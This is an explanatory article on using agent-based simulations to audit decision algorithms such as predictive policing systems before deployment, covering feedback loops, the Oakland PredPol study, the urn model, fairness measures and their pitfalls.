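# Agent-based simulation as an audit of decision algorithms before deployment

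## What a simulation audit is and why feedback calls for one

A simulation audit tests a decision algorithm on a simulated population to find harmful effects before anyone uses the algorithm on real people. These algorithms allocate things such as loans, donor organs, school places or police patrols. The case for simulating them is strongest when they learn from data that their own earlier decisions helped to produce. The usual tool is the agent-based model, a simulation in which individual actors follow stated rules and system-wide results arise from their interaction. Predictive policing, the use of past crime records to decide where officers go, has attracted the most work of this kind.

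A police department might use an algorithm that sends patrols each day to the districts with the most recorded crime. Officers on patrol find and record offences that nobody would have reported, and the algorithm uses the updated records to allocate the next patrols. This is a feedback loop, in which the algorithm's decisions change the data that shape its later decisions.

It is easier to see what goes wrong if we separate the crimes that happen from the crimes that get recorded. True events are all the crimes committed, whether or not anyone recorded them, and no police department has a list of them. Reported events enter the records because a victim or witness told the police, and the reporting rate is the share of true events reported this way. Detected events enter the records because an officer was present to find them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler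 and colleagues, 2017) calls these discovered incidents.

### Why a fixed dataset misses the problem

Suppose two districts, North and South, each have 100 crimes a month, and residents of each report 40 of them. The department has one patrol car and happens to keep it in North, where its officers detect 15 more. The records then show 55 crimes in North and 40 in South, and an algorithm trained on them forecasts more crime in North. The ordinary test is to hold back the latest month of records and compare the forecast with them. That month also shows 55 and 40, because the car was in North then too, so the algorithm scores perfectly. The test does not reveal that the two districts have the same amount of crime. It also does not show what would happen if the department bought a second car, sent it to North because of the forecast, and detected another 10 crimes there. The records would then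 show 65 and 40, although each district still had 100 crimes.

*ML-fairness-gym* (Srinivasan, 2020), which presents a Google toolkit for such simulations, distinguishes two faults in a held-out dataset. It can be incomplete, because a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends her the money. It is also static, so it does not show how the bank's decisions change the people it will later judge. Someone who borrows and defaults, for example, will have a lower credit score when she next applies.

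Better data could cure the incompleteness, but they would not stop the data from shifting once the algorithm is running. Kristian Lum makes this point about a simulation that she and William Isaac built from drug-crime records in Oakland, California. They tested PredPol, a patrol-forecasting system in which each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted risk nearby. The algorithm would have sent police to places where they would target Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was about equal, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. One might blame the Oakland records for that. But Lum argues, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), that even a department with representative crime data would find them becoming unrepresentative once it applied the algorithm. (HRDAG is the Human Rights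 Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organisation.)

Machine-learning researchers call the general case performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a repeated cycle in which someone fits a model and its deployment shifts the data on which the next version must work. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) extends the idea to every prediction that concerns people, which seems too broad, since a forecast that nobody hears about or acts on changes nothing. The bank's decisions change the applicants themselves, whereas the patrols may change only the records and not the amount of crime, a difference that matters for anyone building a simulation.

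Checking only one step ahead can also miss long-term effects. In Srinivasan's lending simulation, one version of the bank had to approve the same share of creditworthy applicants in two groups at every step. The group that started with lower scores received far more loans over the run, but its average credit score fell further behind because the bank had lent to more people who then defaulted. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), which introduces a newer lending simulator, cites earlier work where single-step analyses failed to predict long-term behaviour even with two groups and a fixed pool of applicants.

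### The parts of an agent-based model

The agents in a patrol model are residents and officers. Each has a state, which consists of the facts the program tracks about it, such as its location, its group and whether police have arrested it. Rules determine what an agent does given its state and surroundings. For example, an officer who witnesses a crime makes an arrest. The program runs in time steps, perhaps one simulated day each, and at every step it applies the rules to the agents and updates their states. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of methods for analysing simulations, adds a further component, the environment, which is the space or network in which agents meet.

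When a rule gives a probability, the program picks the outcome at random. For example, a resident who witnesses a burglary might have a 40% chance of reporting it. Two runs from the same starting point can therefore end differently, so modellers run the program many times and look at the spread of results.

In an audit, the algorithm under test runs as a component of the simulation. At each step it reads the simulated records and allocates patrols, the simulated officers carry out the allocation, and whatever they find goes into the records. Unlike a police chief, the auditor has a complete list of the simulated crimes and can compare where the patrols went with where the crime was.

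The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic demonstration of why simulation is useful. In "Dynamic Models of Segregation" (1971), he used coins and graph paper to place two kinds of agent on a grid. An agent stays where it is if enough of its neighbours are of its own kind, and otherwise moves. Agents willing to live as a local minority, as long as about a third of their neighbours are like them, still end up in blocks where most neighbours are alike. No agent wants segregation, and the outcome would be hard to guess from the rule. The model shows that mild preferences are enough to produce segregation, but not that real cities became segregated this way. Similarly, a harm that appears in a simulation is one the algorithm could produce under the simulated conditions, not a forecast that it will.

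Cruz Cortés and Ghosh (2020), in *An Invitation to System-Wide Algorithmic Fairness*, built a similarly simple model of police and courts. Two groups of residents move about a grid and commit crimes at the same constant rate. The officers start unevenly spread between the groups, and each officer has probability θ of heading for places with a history of crime. A court decides at random whether to jail each person they arrest, with the same odds for everyone.

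Fairness tests usually examine the court alone, and this court passes. Write *J* = 1 for a jail verdict, *R* = 0 for a person who would not reoffend, *A* = 1 for an arrest and *G* for the group. The false positive rate among arrested people, P(*J* = 1 | *R* = 0, *A* = 1, *G*), is some constant *c* for both groups. But only arrested people can go to jail, so the rate for the group as a whole is

P(*J* = 1 | *R* = 0, *G*) = *c* × P(*A* = 1 | *R* = 0, *G*).

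If police arrest the harmless members of one group twice as often, those people go to jail twice as often, even though the court treats every defendant alike. An audit of the court's decisions alone would miss this disparity. In averages over 30 runs, with equal crime rates throughout, low values of θ gave nearly equal arrest rates, and high values gave disparities that could keep growing.

### How it differs from other tests

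"Audit" is a slightly awkward word for this kind of simulation. Bandy (2021) reviewed 62 algorithm audits in *Problematic Machine Behavior* and defined them as empirical studies of public algorithmic systems, meaning those already used in areas such as commerce, policing and education. Bandy excluded a study that simulated hypothetical recommendation algorithms to look for echo chambers, because the study examined no real-world algorithm. By that standard, a simulation of an unreleased system is not an audit. The word is still defensible when the auditor runs the actual code that a city or bank plans to use, but less so when the auditor runs a rough imitation.

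Audits of deployed systems can observe real behaviour, but they give the auditor less control than a simulation does. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on the social network X for 24 days around and after the 2024 US election, each operated by a language model with a fixed persona. The personalised feed amplified toxic, polarising and right-leaning posts relative to the chronological one. These accounts resemble the agents of an agent-based model, but they ran on the real platform, which the researchers could not reset. An outside auditor sees only the histories that actually unfold and cannot rerun the algorithm on the same history with one input changed. By the time such an audit can start, the system is already affecting the public.

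A controlled trial gives firmer evidence about cause and effect, but only for the period it covers. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day officers received a map of 20 small target areas, and a random draw decided whether the map came from the forecasting algorithm or a human analyst. The racial and ethnic make-up of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded the predictive policing company PredPol, but the random assignment gives the comparison a fair degree of protection against that conflict of interest.

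The trial's design could hardly detect slow feedback. Algorithm days and analyst days alternated in the same divisions, so an entry that officers made on one kind of day was in the files on the other. A gradual drift in the records would affect both, and the comparison would mostly miss it. The longest of the three runs lasted 239 days, and the trial did not examine where patrols concentrate after long use, as Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. Brantingham and colleagues class the simulation studies as hypothetical scenarios or thought experiments, but grant that they show a need to check for biased arrests. Both descriptions seem right, since the simulations have to invent arrests to study the long-term effects that the trial, which measured real arrests, left out.

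A purely mathematical model also uses an invented world, but one small enough to solve on paper. Ensign and colleagues, for instance, represent patrol allocation as draws from an urn of coloured balls and prove where the process must end. Such a proof covers every run, but it becomes hard to obtain once the model has many districts and residents who differ from one another. Agent-based models can handle these cases, and Cruz Cortés and Ghosh prefer them because each agent can have its own characteristics and act on local, imperfect information. However, simulation runs only show what happened under the settings tried, and other settings may produce different results.

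### What the method offers and what it rests on

The most obvious advantage of a simulation is that it can test a policing algorithm without anyone being arrested. Experiments on social systems are slow and expensive, and ethics or logistics often rule them out. A city could not ethically over-patrol a neighbourhood for five years just to see what happens. A program can simulate those five years in an afternoon, then start again from the first day with the same residents and the same potential crimes, but a different rule for allocating patrols. The difference between the runs is the effect of the rule within that simulated world, and a real city can't provide this comparison.

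The audit's value then depends on whether the simulated world resembles the real one. Calibration and validation both bear on this, and outsiders easily confuse them. Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches chosen data. Validation means testing whether the model represents the real system well enough for a stated use. A perfectly calibrated model can still fail validation. If a district's records show 40 reported crimes a month, a modeller can match them with 100 true crimes and a reporting rate of 40 per cent, or with 80 true crimes and a rate of 50 per cent. Both versions produce the same simulated records, but the first leaves 60 unreported crimes that patrols could detect and the second leaves 40, and the strength of the feedback depends on that number.

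The main difficulty is that the answer depends on behaviour the modeller has to assume. In Cruz Cortés and Ghosh's model, the parameter θ, the officers' readiness to follow past crime, determines whether the result is near-equality or runaway disparity. They varied θ but did not measure it in any police force. That was reasonable for a demonstration, but a city auditing its own patrols would need to know its value. Lum's argument about Oakland depends on a similar condition. The algorithm recommends the targeted places more and more if police find additional crime there, and how much they find depends on what officers do on arrival and how offenders and residents respond.

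*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025), a framework for simulating long-term fairness, is meant to work without a perfectly accurate model of the surroundings. The analyst runs the system under many combinations of design choices and assumed behaviour, and ranks the individual choices and behaviours by how much they affect fairness over time. Developers can then watch those factors closely or design around them. This is a sensible use of simulation, and probably the best one when data are thin. But the ranking cannot include a response that the analyst left out of the model, however much it matters in the real city.

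### The law on testing before deployment

No public body appears to require a simulated feedback test before a decision algorithm is deployed. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Its *Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing later inputs, and to address such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". That clause does not specify a test, and the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start only on 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). In the United States, the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh told a workshop that police technologies generally enter use without the prior cost-benefit analysis that drugs undergo, and another speaker, Rashida Richardson, wanted federal grants to require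 public evaluations before and after adoption (National Academies, *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches*, 2025).

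## Choosing the algorithm, the alternative and the measures

Before building a simulation, an auditor has to decide whether it is meant to show if an algorithm could cause a certain harm at all, if it would do better than another system, or how large its effect would be. Each of these questions needs stronger evidence than the one before, and people often draw conclusions about a harder question from a simulation that only provides enough evidence for an easier one.

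### What the audit is meant to find out

A simulation can show that a harm is possible by producing it under one plausible set of assumptions. Lum defended the Oakland simulation on roughly these grounds. Critics had objected that PredPol learns from crime reports, not arrests, and that it does not forecast drug crime. Lum replied in HRDAG's FAQs that the Oakland data also included reports that led to no arrest, but that the argument about feedback did not depend on exactly which records the algorithm started with. This is a good answer to whether runaway patrols are possible, but it doesn't tell a city how likely they are with its own software.

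To rank two systems reliably, a model's errors must affect both about equally. *Model Accuracy*, a section of a textbook on urban operations research, explains that a model whose main result is wrong by a factor of two can still rank the alternatives correctly as long as the factor stays constant. Suppose two patrol systems would really produce racial gaps of 5 and 8 percentage points. A model that doubles both gaps gives 10 and 16, which preserves the ranking, but one that doubles only the first gives 10 and 8, which reverses it.

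Errors that affect some systems more than others are quite likely in policing. If a modeller exaggerates how many unreported crimes an officer finds, the simulation inflates the feedback most for the system that concentrates its officers most. The auditor should therefore vary the doubtful assumptions and check whether the systems' ranking changes. When Semsar and colleagues varied the reporting rate in their Baltimore simulation, the differences between systems changed in size, but the ranking on average fairness and accuracy mostly stayed the same.

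To estimate the size of an effect, the auditor cannot rely on errors cancelling out, and needs measured values for the city in question and preferably some past outcomes to compare with the model's output. In She and colleagues' policing simulation, average unfairness between districts rose from 0.739% to 21.522%. But that average covers 105 combinations of assumed values, such as police discovering 80 to 100% of incidents in hot spots and 20 to 50% elsewhere, and the researchers did not check the results against a real city. The rise suggests that feedback can matter a great deal, but the 21.522% figure is not a forecast for any particular city.

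Law (2022) says that no simulation model is absolutely valid, and that improving validity beyond a certain level can be expensive because it may require extensive data collection. An auditor who only needs to rank the options can reasonably stop validating sooner than one who has promised the city a numerical estimate.

### The vendor's code or a reconstruction

Ideally the auditor would run the code that the city plans to use, but vendors often keep it secret. Bandy found that researchers had rarely used code audits. Simulations of PredPol have instead relied on published descriptions. For example, Semsar and colleagues programmed a simplified version of the algorithm from a 2015 paper.

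Even an expert can get a different result from the same published method. Benbouzid reports in *Values and Consequences in Predictive Machine Evaluation* that he asked David Marsan, the French seismologist whose earthquake model had inspired PredPol's, to run the method on Chicago crime data that the PredPol researchers had also used. Marsan found that contagion, the tendency of one crime to trigger others nearby, contributed only 1.7% in his best model, and he doubted that the method could beat an ordinary map of past crime. Mohler, the PredPol co-founder, replied that the strength of contagion varied from 0 to 0.5 between cities and crime types, and that Marsan's version, with over 30 parameters, might be fitting noise.

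This disagreement matters a lot for an audit. If contagion is close to zero, a newly recorded burglary barely changes the next day's patrols, but if it is 0.5, the burglary shifts them strongly towards the same streets and the feedback is faster. Two careful reconstructions could therefore produce different estimates of the feedback that the auditor wants to measure.

A similar case outside policing is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to judge whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, partly reconstructed the score and found that its relationship with age seemed to be nonlinear, although its documentation stated, and ProPublica's analysis assumed, that it was linear. Once they subtracted their estimate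 of the age effect, the score no longer necessarily depended on race. However, they lacked the questionnaire answers behind some of the score's inputs, and they acknowledge that only its designers could verify their reconstruction.

A reconstruction also leaves out how police departments use the software. The Markup (2021), a news organisation working with Gizmodo, analysed 5.9 million actual PredPol predictions for 38 US jurisdictions, which the company had left on an unsecured server. Some departments were forecasting drug crimes, against the company's advice. Jacksonville, Texas, had set up too many daily shifts and so received repeat predictions. One small area of the city, with 1,810 residents, received 12,187 predictions in nearly two years. In Plainfield, New Jersey, the records showed officers responding to less than 2% of predictions, although the department may not have logged every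 visit. If those records are right, a simulation in which officers always go where the algorithm sends them would badly overstate the algorithm's influence in Plainfield.

A rebuilt algorithm is good enough to show that a harm is possible, but it is weaker evidence for ranking a particular product. Semsar and colleagues found that different algorithms placed officers differently from the first simulated day. Lum argues that any reasonable machine-learning model would have made very similar predictions from the Oakland data, which would mean that a reconstruction loses little, but that seems too strong given this finding. An auditor without the code should at least ask for a sample of the vendor's predictions and check that the rebuilt version reproduces them from the same inputs. Without this check, the findings apply only to a PredPol-like algorithm.

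### Comparing with current practice

A city that rejects a forecasting system will still send its patrols somewhere, so an audit should compare the system with the method the city uses now. A racial gap of 10 percentage points under the system would count against it if the present method produces a gap of 5, but in its favour if the present method produces a gap of 20. Comparing the system with a perfect allocation would show only that it is imperfect.

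Lum and Isaac compared Oakland's police records with an estimate of where drug users lived. This suited their purpose of showing that the records misrepresent drug crime, but we cannot tell from it whether PredPol would have been worse than Oakland's existing patrols.

In many departments the existing method is hot spot policing, which sends patrols to the places where recent crime records are densest. Semsar and colleagues imitated it with kernel density estimation (KDE). The program places a small, smooth hump on the map at each recorded crime and adds the humps together, so the map is highest where crimes cluster. They ran one version on the latest month of records, which is closer to what police analysts do, and another on a year of records, to match the data their version of PredPol received. Running both was sensible because PredPol might have outperformed the one-month version merely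 because it had more data.

Neither version includes the judgement of a commander who knows, say, that a troublesome bar has closed. Where a city has logs of its past deployments, the auditor should check the imitation against them. If current practice is bad, an algorithm could improve on it and still be a poor choice, so the comparison should also include any other option the city could realistically adopt, such as a modified algorithm or fewer patrols.

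### Four measures and an example

Semsar and colleagues use measures that suit most patrol audits. Here, *pᵢ* is neighbourhood *i*'s share of all officers and *cᵢ* is its share of all true crimes.

The gap in police share compares the average neighbourhood of one group with the average neighbourhood of another:

share gap = | mean of *pᵢ* in group 1's neighbourhoods − mean of *pᵢ* in group 2's |

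The gap in police-to-crime ratio does the same after dividing by crime:

ratio gap = | mean of *pᵢ*/*cᵢ* in group 1's neighbourhoods − mean of *pᵢ*/*cᵢ* in group 2's |

A ratio of 1 means a neighbourhood gets officers in proportion to its crime. The program adds a small constant to every count to avoid dividing by zero when a neighbourhood has no crime.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income, ignores groups and measures how unevenly something is spread over all *n* neighbourhoods. Sort the values from smallest to largest and let *Sᵢ* be the sum of the first *i* of them. Then

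*G* = (1/*n*) × [*n* + 1 − 2 × (*S*₁ + *S*₂ + … + *Sₙ*) / *Sₙ*].

It is 0 when every neighbourhood has the same value and approaches 1 when one neighbourhood out of many has everything. The auditor can apply it to officer numbers or to police-to-crime ratios.

Accuracy is the share of crimes detected, which is the number of detected crimes divided by the number of true crimes.

Suppose a city has two areas. Area A has 60% of the crime and is home to one group, and area B has 40% and is home to another. If A gets 75% of the patrols and B gets 25%, the share gap is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The ratios of patrol share to crime share are 0.75/0.60 = 1.25 and 0.25/0.40 = 0.625, so the ratio gap is 0.625. To calculate detections, we need an assumption about how officers find crime. If the chance of detecting a crime is 0.4 times the area's share of patrols, it is 30% in A and 10% in B. Out of 100 crimes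 across the city, police would then detect 18 of the 60 in A and 4 of the 40 in B.

| Measure | 75/25 | 60/40 | 50/50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in police share | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Gap in police-to-crime ratio | 0.625 | 0 | 0.417 |
| Gini coefficient of officers | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Share of crimes detected | 22% | 20.8% | 20% |

The 50/50 split scores best on the share gap and the Gini coefficient of officers, 60/40 on the ratio gap, and 75/25 on the share of crimes detected. The equal split gives B one and a half times as many officers per crime as A, even though it sounds fair. The detection result is the least robust, because it depends on the assumed formula. If each extra officer in an area finds fewer new crimes than the last, the advantage of 75/25 shrinks and can disappear.

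The ratio gap also depends on accurate crime figures. Suppose the auditor used police records, and past patrols had skewed them so that A appeared to have 75% of the crime. The 75/25 split would then have a ratio gap of zero and look proportionate.

The share of crimes detected leaves out the crimes a patrol prevents. Outside a simulation, prevention also makes the accuracy of predictions hard to measure, as The Markup's *How we assessed the accuracy of predictive policing software* (2023) explains. If an officer visits a predicted location and no crime happens, the prediction may have been wrong or the visit may have deterred the offender.

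### What the measures can hide

Both gaps are absolute values, so they do not show which group gets more police. Suppose the share in Black neighbourhoods starts 4 points above the share in White ones and ends 3 points below it. The absolute gap falls from 4 to 3, which looks like a slight improvement, but the imbalance has reversed and may still be growing. The risk is real because the racial gaps that shrank in Semsar and colleagues' runs were ones where patrols were shifting from one group towards the other. Reporting the gap with its sign would reveal such a reversal and takes no extra work.

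Averaging over neighbourhoods also gives small and large ones equal weight. For example, four neighbourhoods might each get a quarter of the patrols. Two are Black, with 1,000 residents each, and two are White, with 5,000 each. The share gap is zero, yet Black residents have five times as many officers per head. With the ratio gap, a neighbourhood with 1% of the officers and 0.1% of the crime has a ratio of 10 and can dominate its group's average.

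How an audit labels neighbourhoods also affects its results. Semsar and colleagues label each one by its largest group, so a neighbourhood with 21 Black, 20 White and 10 Latino residents counts as Black, although most of its residents are not Black. The Markup found that such labels can hide who lives where the patrols go. It examined 46 majority-White census areas with fairly stable populations, and in 36 of them the predictions fell most often on blocks with higher percentages of Black or Latino residents. In one such area in Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where almost everyone was Latino. These areas were a small part of The Markup's data, but an audit that used majority labels would have counted all their predictions as policing of White neighbourhoods.

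An auditor can deal with much of this by calculating officers per resident in the smallest areas available, then averaging the figure over the members of each group, wherever they live. This method still assumes that patrols affect the people who live nearby. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions were for shopping-centre car parks and sports fields in affluent White neighbourhoods, where the people police stop may well live elsewhere.

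Averages over time can hide a worsening trend. Suppose one system's gap rises steadily from 0.02 to 0.18 over a year, while another's stays at 0.12. The first has the lower average, 0.10, but its gap is larger after about seven and a half months and is still growing when the simulation ends. In Baltimore, PredPol was fairer than hot spot policing on average in most settings, but its bias often grew faster.

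She and colleagues propose two measures of change. The average increase in unfairness is the mean over the whole run minus the starting value, and the maximum increase is the highest value minus the starting value. These are 0.08 and 0.16 for the system that gets worse, and both are zero for the steady one. But a system that starts with a large gap and keeps it also scores zero, so an audit should report the level of unfairness alongside these measures. The simplest safeguard is to plot the gap for every day of the run.

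### Who should choose the measures

Which row of the table matters most depends partly on whether we think of a patrol as a service or a burden, so no calculation can settle it. In 2018, The Markup reports, researchers led by one of PredPol's founders found that the algorithm would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as White residents. They also found a way to reduce the disparity, with some loss of accuracy. The company did not adopt it, and its chief executive said that the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". The Markup, by contrast, compares frequent police contact to exposure to a pollutant. Both views can be right about the same patrol, which may reassure someone whose house was recently burgled and frighten a teenager whom officers keep stopping.

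Technical evaluators also have their own preferences. Benbouzid found that PredPol's developers judged their algorithm by how many crimes it captured compared with rival methods. Marsan instead wanted to know whether it described how crime spreads, but neither test covers who gets policed.

She and colleagues have the developer specify the fairness criteria, and suggest consulting stakeholders such as policymakers about how the surroundings behave. This seems nearly the wrong way round, because surveys are better than opinions for finding out how often residents report burglaries, and a developer has no special authority on what counts as a fair distribution of police. Semsar and colleagues recommend involving community stakeholders and domain experts in defining further measures, which is better, though residents will disagree and someone has to decide.

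The elected body accountable for the police is the natural one to choose the measures, after hearing from people in the most heavily patrolled neighbourhoods and from victims of crime. The auditor should use small examples to show its members which outcomes score well on each measure. They should put their choice in writing before the simulation runs, because anyone who has already seen the results could pick the measure on which their preferred system scores best.

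## Building the feedback loop

A patrol audit repeats the same five steps for every simulated day:

1. Predict. The algorithm estimates each neighbourhood's risk of crime from the records so far.
2. Allocate. The program turns those estimates into a number of officers for each neighbourhood.
3. Detect. For each true crime that day, a random draw decides whether the officers there find it.
4. Record. The program adds the detected crimes to the records, along with any that residents report.
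5. Retrain. The algorithm refits itself to the longer records, and the next day begins.

The cycle needs some records to start from. Semsar and colleagues began with Baltimore's recorded crimes from before 1 January 2019 and treated them all as detected. For later days, they used the city's recorded crimes as the true crimes, so their simulated patrols could find crimes but not prevent them.

The feedback enters at step 4. To measure its effect, an auditor can simulate the same city again without adding the detected crimes and take the difference between the two runs.

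### Two prediction rules

Kernel density estimation, the usual stand-in for hot spot policing, adds up one hump per recorded crime. If *N* crimes fall within the chosen period and crime *i* happened at location *xᵢ*, the estimated density at a point *x* is

*f*(*x*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *K*(*x* − *xᵢ*), where *K*(*u*) = exp(−|*u*|² / 2*h*²) / (2π*h*²).

The bandwidth *h* sets the width of the humps, each of which falls to 61% of its peak at a distance *h* from the crime and to 14% at 2*h*. Officers return to the same few streets if the bandwidth is small and spread over a district if it is large. Each crime has full weight until it is older than the chosen period, after which it is ignored.

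PredPol uses a self-exciting process, borrowed from seismology. Its predicted crime rate for neighbourhood *n* on day *t* is

λₙ(*t*) = μₙ + Σ θω*e*^(−ω(*t* − *tᵢ*)),

where the sum runs over the crimes already recorded in that neighbourhood and *tᵢ* is the day of crime *i*. The background rate μₙ is the crime that would happen anyway. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime triggers, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. With θ = 0.3 and ω = 0.1, for example, a burglary immediately adds 0.03 to the expected number of crimes per day. The addition halves after a week and is down to 0.0015 after a month. In this simplified version a crime raises the risk only in its own neighbourhood, whereas a kernel hump spills over the boundary.

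An extra detection causes a short-lived rise in the forecast through the sum. The program also estimates μₙ, θ and ω from the records, so when it refits the model, the extra detection can raise the background rate, which doesn't fade.

The allocation step matters as much as the formula. Semsar and colleagues assign each officer to a neighbourhood at random, with probabilities equal to each neighbourhood's share of the city's total predicted rate. Other simulations send patrols only to the highest-ranked places. If two neighbourhoods have predicted rates of 11 and 10, the random method gives them about 52% and 48% of the officers over time, but a single patrol that always goes to the top-ranked neighbourhood will never visit the other. The allocation step can therefore make patrols very concentrated before any feedback occurs.

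### How simulated officers find crime

In Semsar and colleagues' simulation, each officer in a neighbourhood has the same probability *p* of detecting a given crime there, independently of the others. All *k* officers miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one of them finds it is

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

They set *p* at 0.5. The table compares this with a much lower value.

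| Officers in the neighbourhood | Detected, *p* = 0.5 | Detected, *p* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 2 | 75% | 10% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 14% |
| 5 | 97% | 23% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 40% |

Semsar and colleagues call 0.5 a neutral baseline, which they chose because nobody has a reliable estimate of the real figure. That value seems far too high, since it means a lone officer finds half the crimes in a neighbourhood, including burglaries behind closed doors.

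The feedback also depends on *p*, the chance that an officer detects a given crime. Suppose two neighbourhoods have equal crime, but one has five officers and the other has one. If only detected crimes enter the records, the first neighbourhood appears to have 4.5 times as much crime when *p* is 0.05, but only 1.9 times as much when *p* is 0.5, because five officers then detect nearly all crimes. If residents also report 40% of crimes, and each crime is recorded only once, the higher value of *p* gives the larger ratio, 1.4 compared with about 1.25. This is because reports make up most of the records when officers detect few crimes. An auditor should therefore try several values of *p*, with and without reported crimes.

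### The Oakland simulation

Much of the later work builds on Lum and Isaac's Oakland study, *To predict and serve?* (2016). They chose drug crime because they could estimate it without police data, using the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health. They combined the survey with a synthetic population, a simulated set of residents whose demographics match the city's, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid.

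Drug use appeared fairly even across Oakland, varying mostly with population density. The police department's 2010 drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two largely non-white and low-income areas. These areas had about 200 times as many as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol on the drug-crime records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. Besides the disparity between Black and white people, it targeted people of other races at 1.5 times the rate for white people, and it targeted low-income households disproportionately. This part of the study had no feedback, because PredPol's recommendations didn't change the records it used the next day, so the disparities came from the existing records.

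A second simulation added the feedback loop. Whenever PredPol flagged a square, the simulation increased the crimes observed there by 20% and fed the added crimes into later forecasts. Over time, the ratio of the predicted crime rate in flagged squares to that in the rest of the city rose further and further above its level in the run without added crimes.

The 20% was an assumption, meant to represent officers who look for more arrests while on patrol. It was a percentage of recorded crimes and did not depend on the survey-based estimate of how many drug users were there.

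### The urn model by hand

Ensign and colleagues used Lum and Isaac's code and data, and also wanted to prove why the feedback loop runs away. Their model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for each crime recorded in A and a black ball for each crime recorded in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of that colour.

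Here is one possible start, in which the officer has a 50% chance of finding a crime in whichever area they visit.

| Day | Red and black balls | Chance of visiting A | Ball drawn | Crime found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 50% | Red | Yes |
| 2 | 2 and 1 | 67% | Red | No |
| 3 | 2 and 1 | 67% | Red | Yes |
| 4 | 3 and 1 | 75% | Black | Yes |
| 5 | 3 and 2 | 60% | | |

By day 4 the officer has a 75% chance of visiting A, although the two areas have the same amount of crime. This outcome is not unusual, because after two finds the urn is equally likely to hold 3 red and 1 black, 2 of each, or 1 red and 3 black. If the officer had chosen the area by tossing a fair coin each day, the even result would have been twice as likely as either of the others.

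The imbalance doesn't even out over time. Ensign and colleagues prove that, when crime rates are equal, the long-run share of visits to A is a random draw from a beta distribution, a family of probability curves between 0 and 1. The curve depends only on the number of balls of each colour at the start. With one of each, the curve is flat, so A is as likely to end up with 90% of the patrols as with 50%.

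If a city starts with a long crime record, A's long-run share will instead probably stay close to its share of that record. With 609 red balls and 379 black ones in the urn at the start, the formula puts A's long-run share at about 62%, and very probably between 59% and 65%. The officer could patrol forever without learning that the two areas have equal crime.

When crime rates differ, the area with more crime eventually takes all the patrols. Write *n* for the number of balls of a colour and λ for the chance of finding a crime on a visit. The next ball added to the urn is red with probability

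*n*_A λ_A / (*n*_A λ_A + *n*_B λ_B).

An area with more balls gets more visits, and each visit to the higher-crime area is more likely to add another ball. Ensign and colleagues give an example in which a visit has a 10% chance of adding a ball in area A and an 11% chance in area B. In the long run the officer goes only to B, although splitting visits in proportion to these chances would send the officer to A almost half the time.

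But the long run can be very long. If we ignore early luck and start with ten balls of each colour, it would take nearly 800 years of daily patrols for B to have twice as many balls as A. Over any period that matters to a city, chance and the old records would affect the patrols far more than such a small difference in crime.

### Adding reported crimes

Reports weaken the loop because they can come from an area the officer didn't visit. In the extended urn, both areas gain balls each day for reported crimes, and the visited area also gains balls for crimes the officer detects. If the two areas have equal crime and residents report it equally, the officer eventually splits visits evenly, whatever the urn held at the start.

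When crime rates differ, the higher-crime area still gets too many patrols, but no longer all of them. If reported and detected crimes get equal weight in the 10% and 11% example, Ensign and colleagues' formula sends 46.4% of patrols to A, where the correct share is 47.6%. With rates of 10% and 30%, A gets 17.7% instead of 25%. Ensign and colleagues point out that the error is small mainly when crime rates are similar, which is when a city has the least use for a forecast.

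The result in which one area gets all the patrols therefore applies to crimes that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug offences. For burglary, which victims often report, the same model predicts a moderate distortion, provided that residents of both areas report the same share of crimes.

### Correcting for unequal visits

An officer who spends 90% of days in A will make about 90% of their finds there, even if both areas have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues correct for this by discarding some finds. After each find, the officer draws a second ball from the urn and adds the new ball only if the two drawn balls differ in colour.

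Suppose the officer detects 100 crimes, 90 in A and 10 in B. A crime detected in A is kept only if the second ball is black, which happens 10% of the time, so about 9 remain. A crime detected in B is kept 90% of the time, so about 9 also remain. The records now show equal crime, but about 82 of the 100 detections have been discarded. One could instead keep every detection and weight it in inverse proportion to the chance of a visit, as survey statisticians do when they sample some groups more heavily than others. Only detected crimes need this correction, because reported crimes don't depend on where the officer went.

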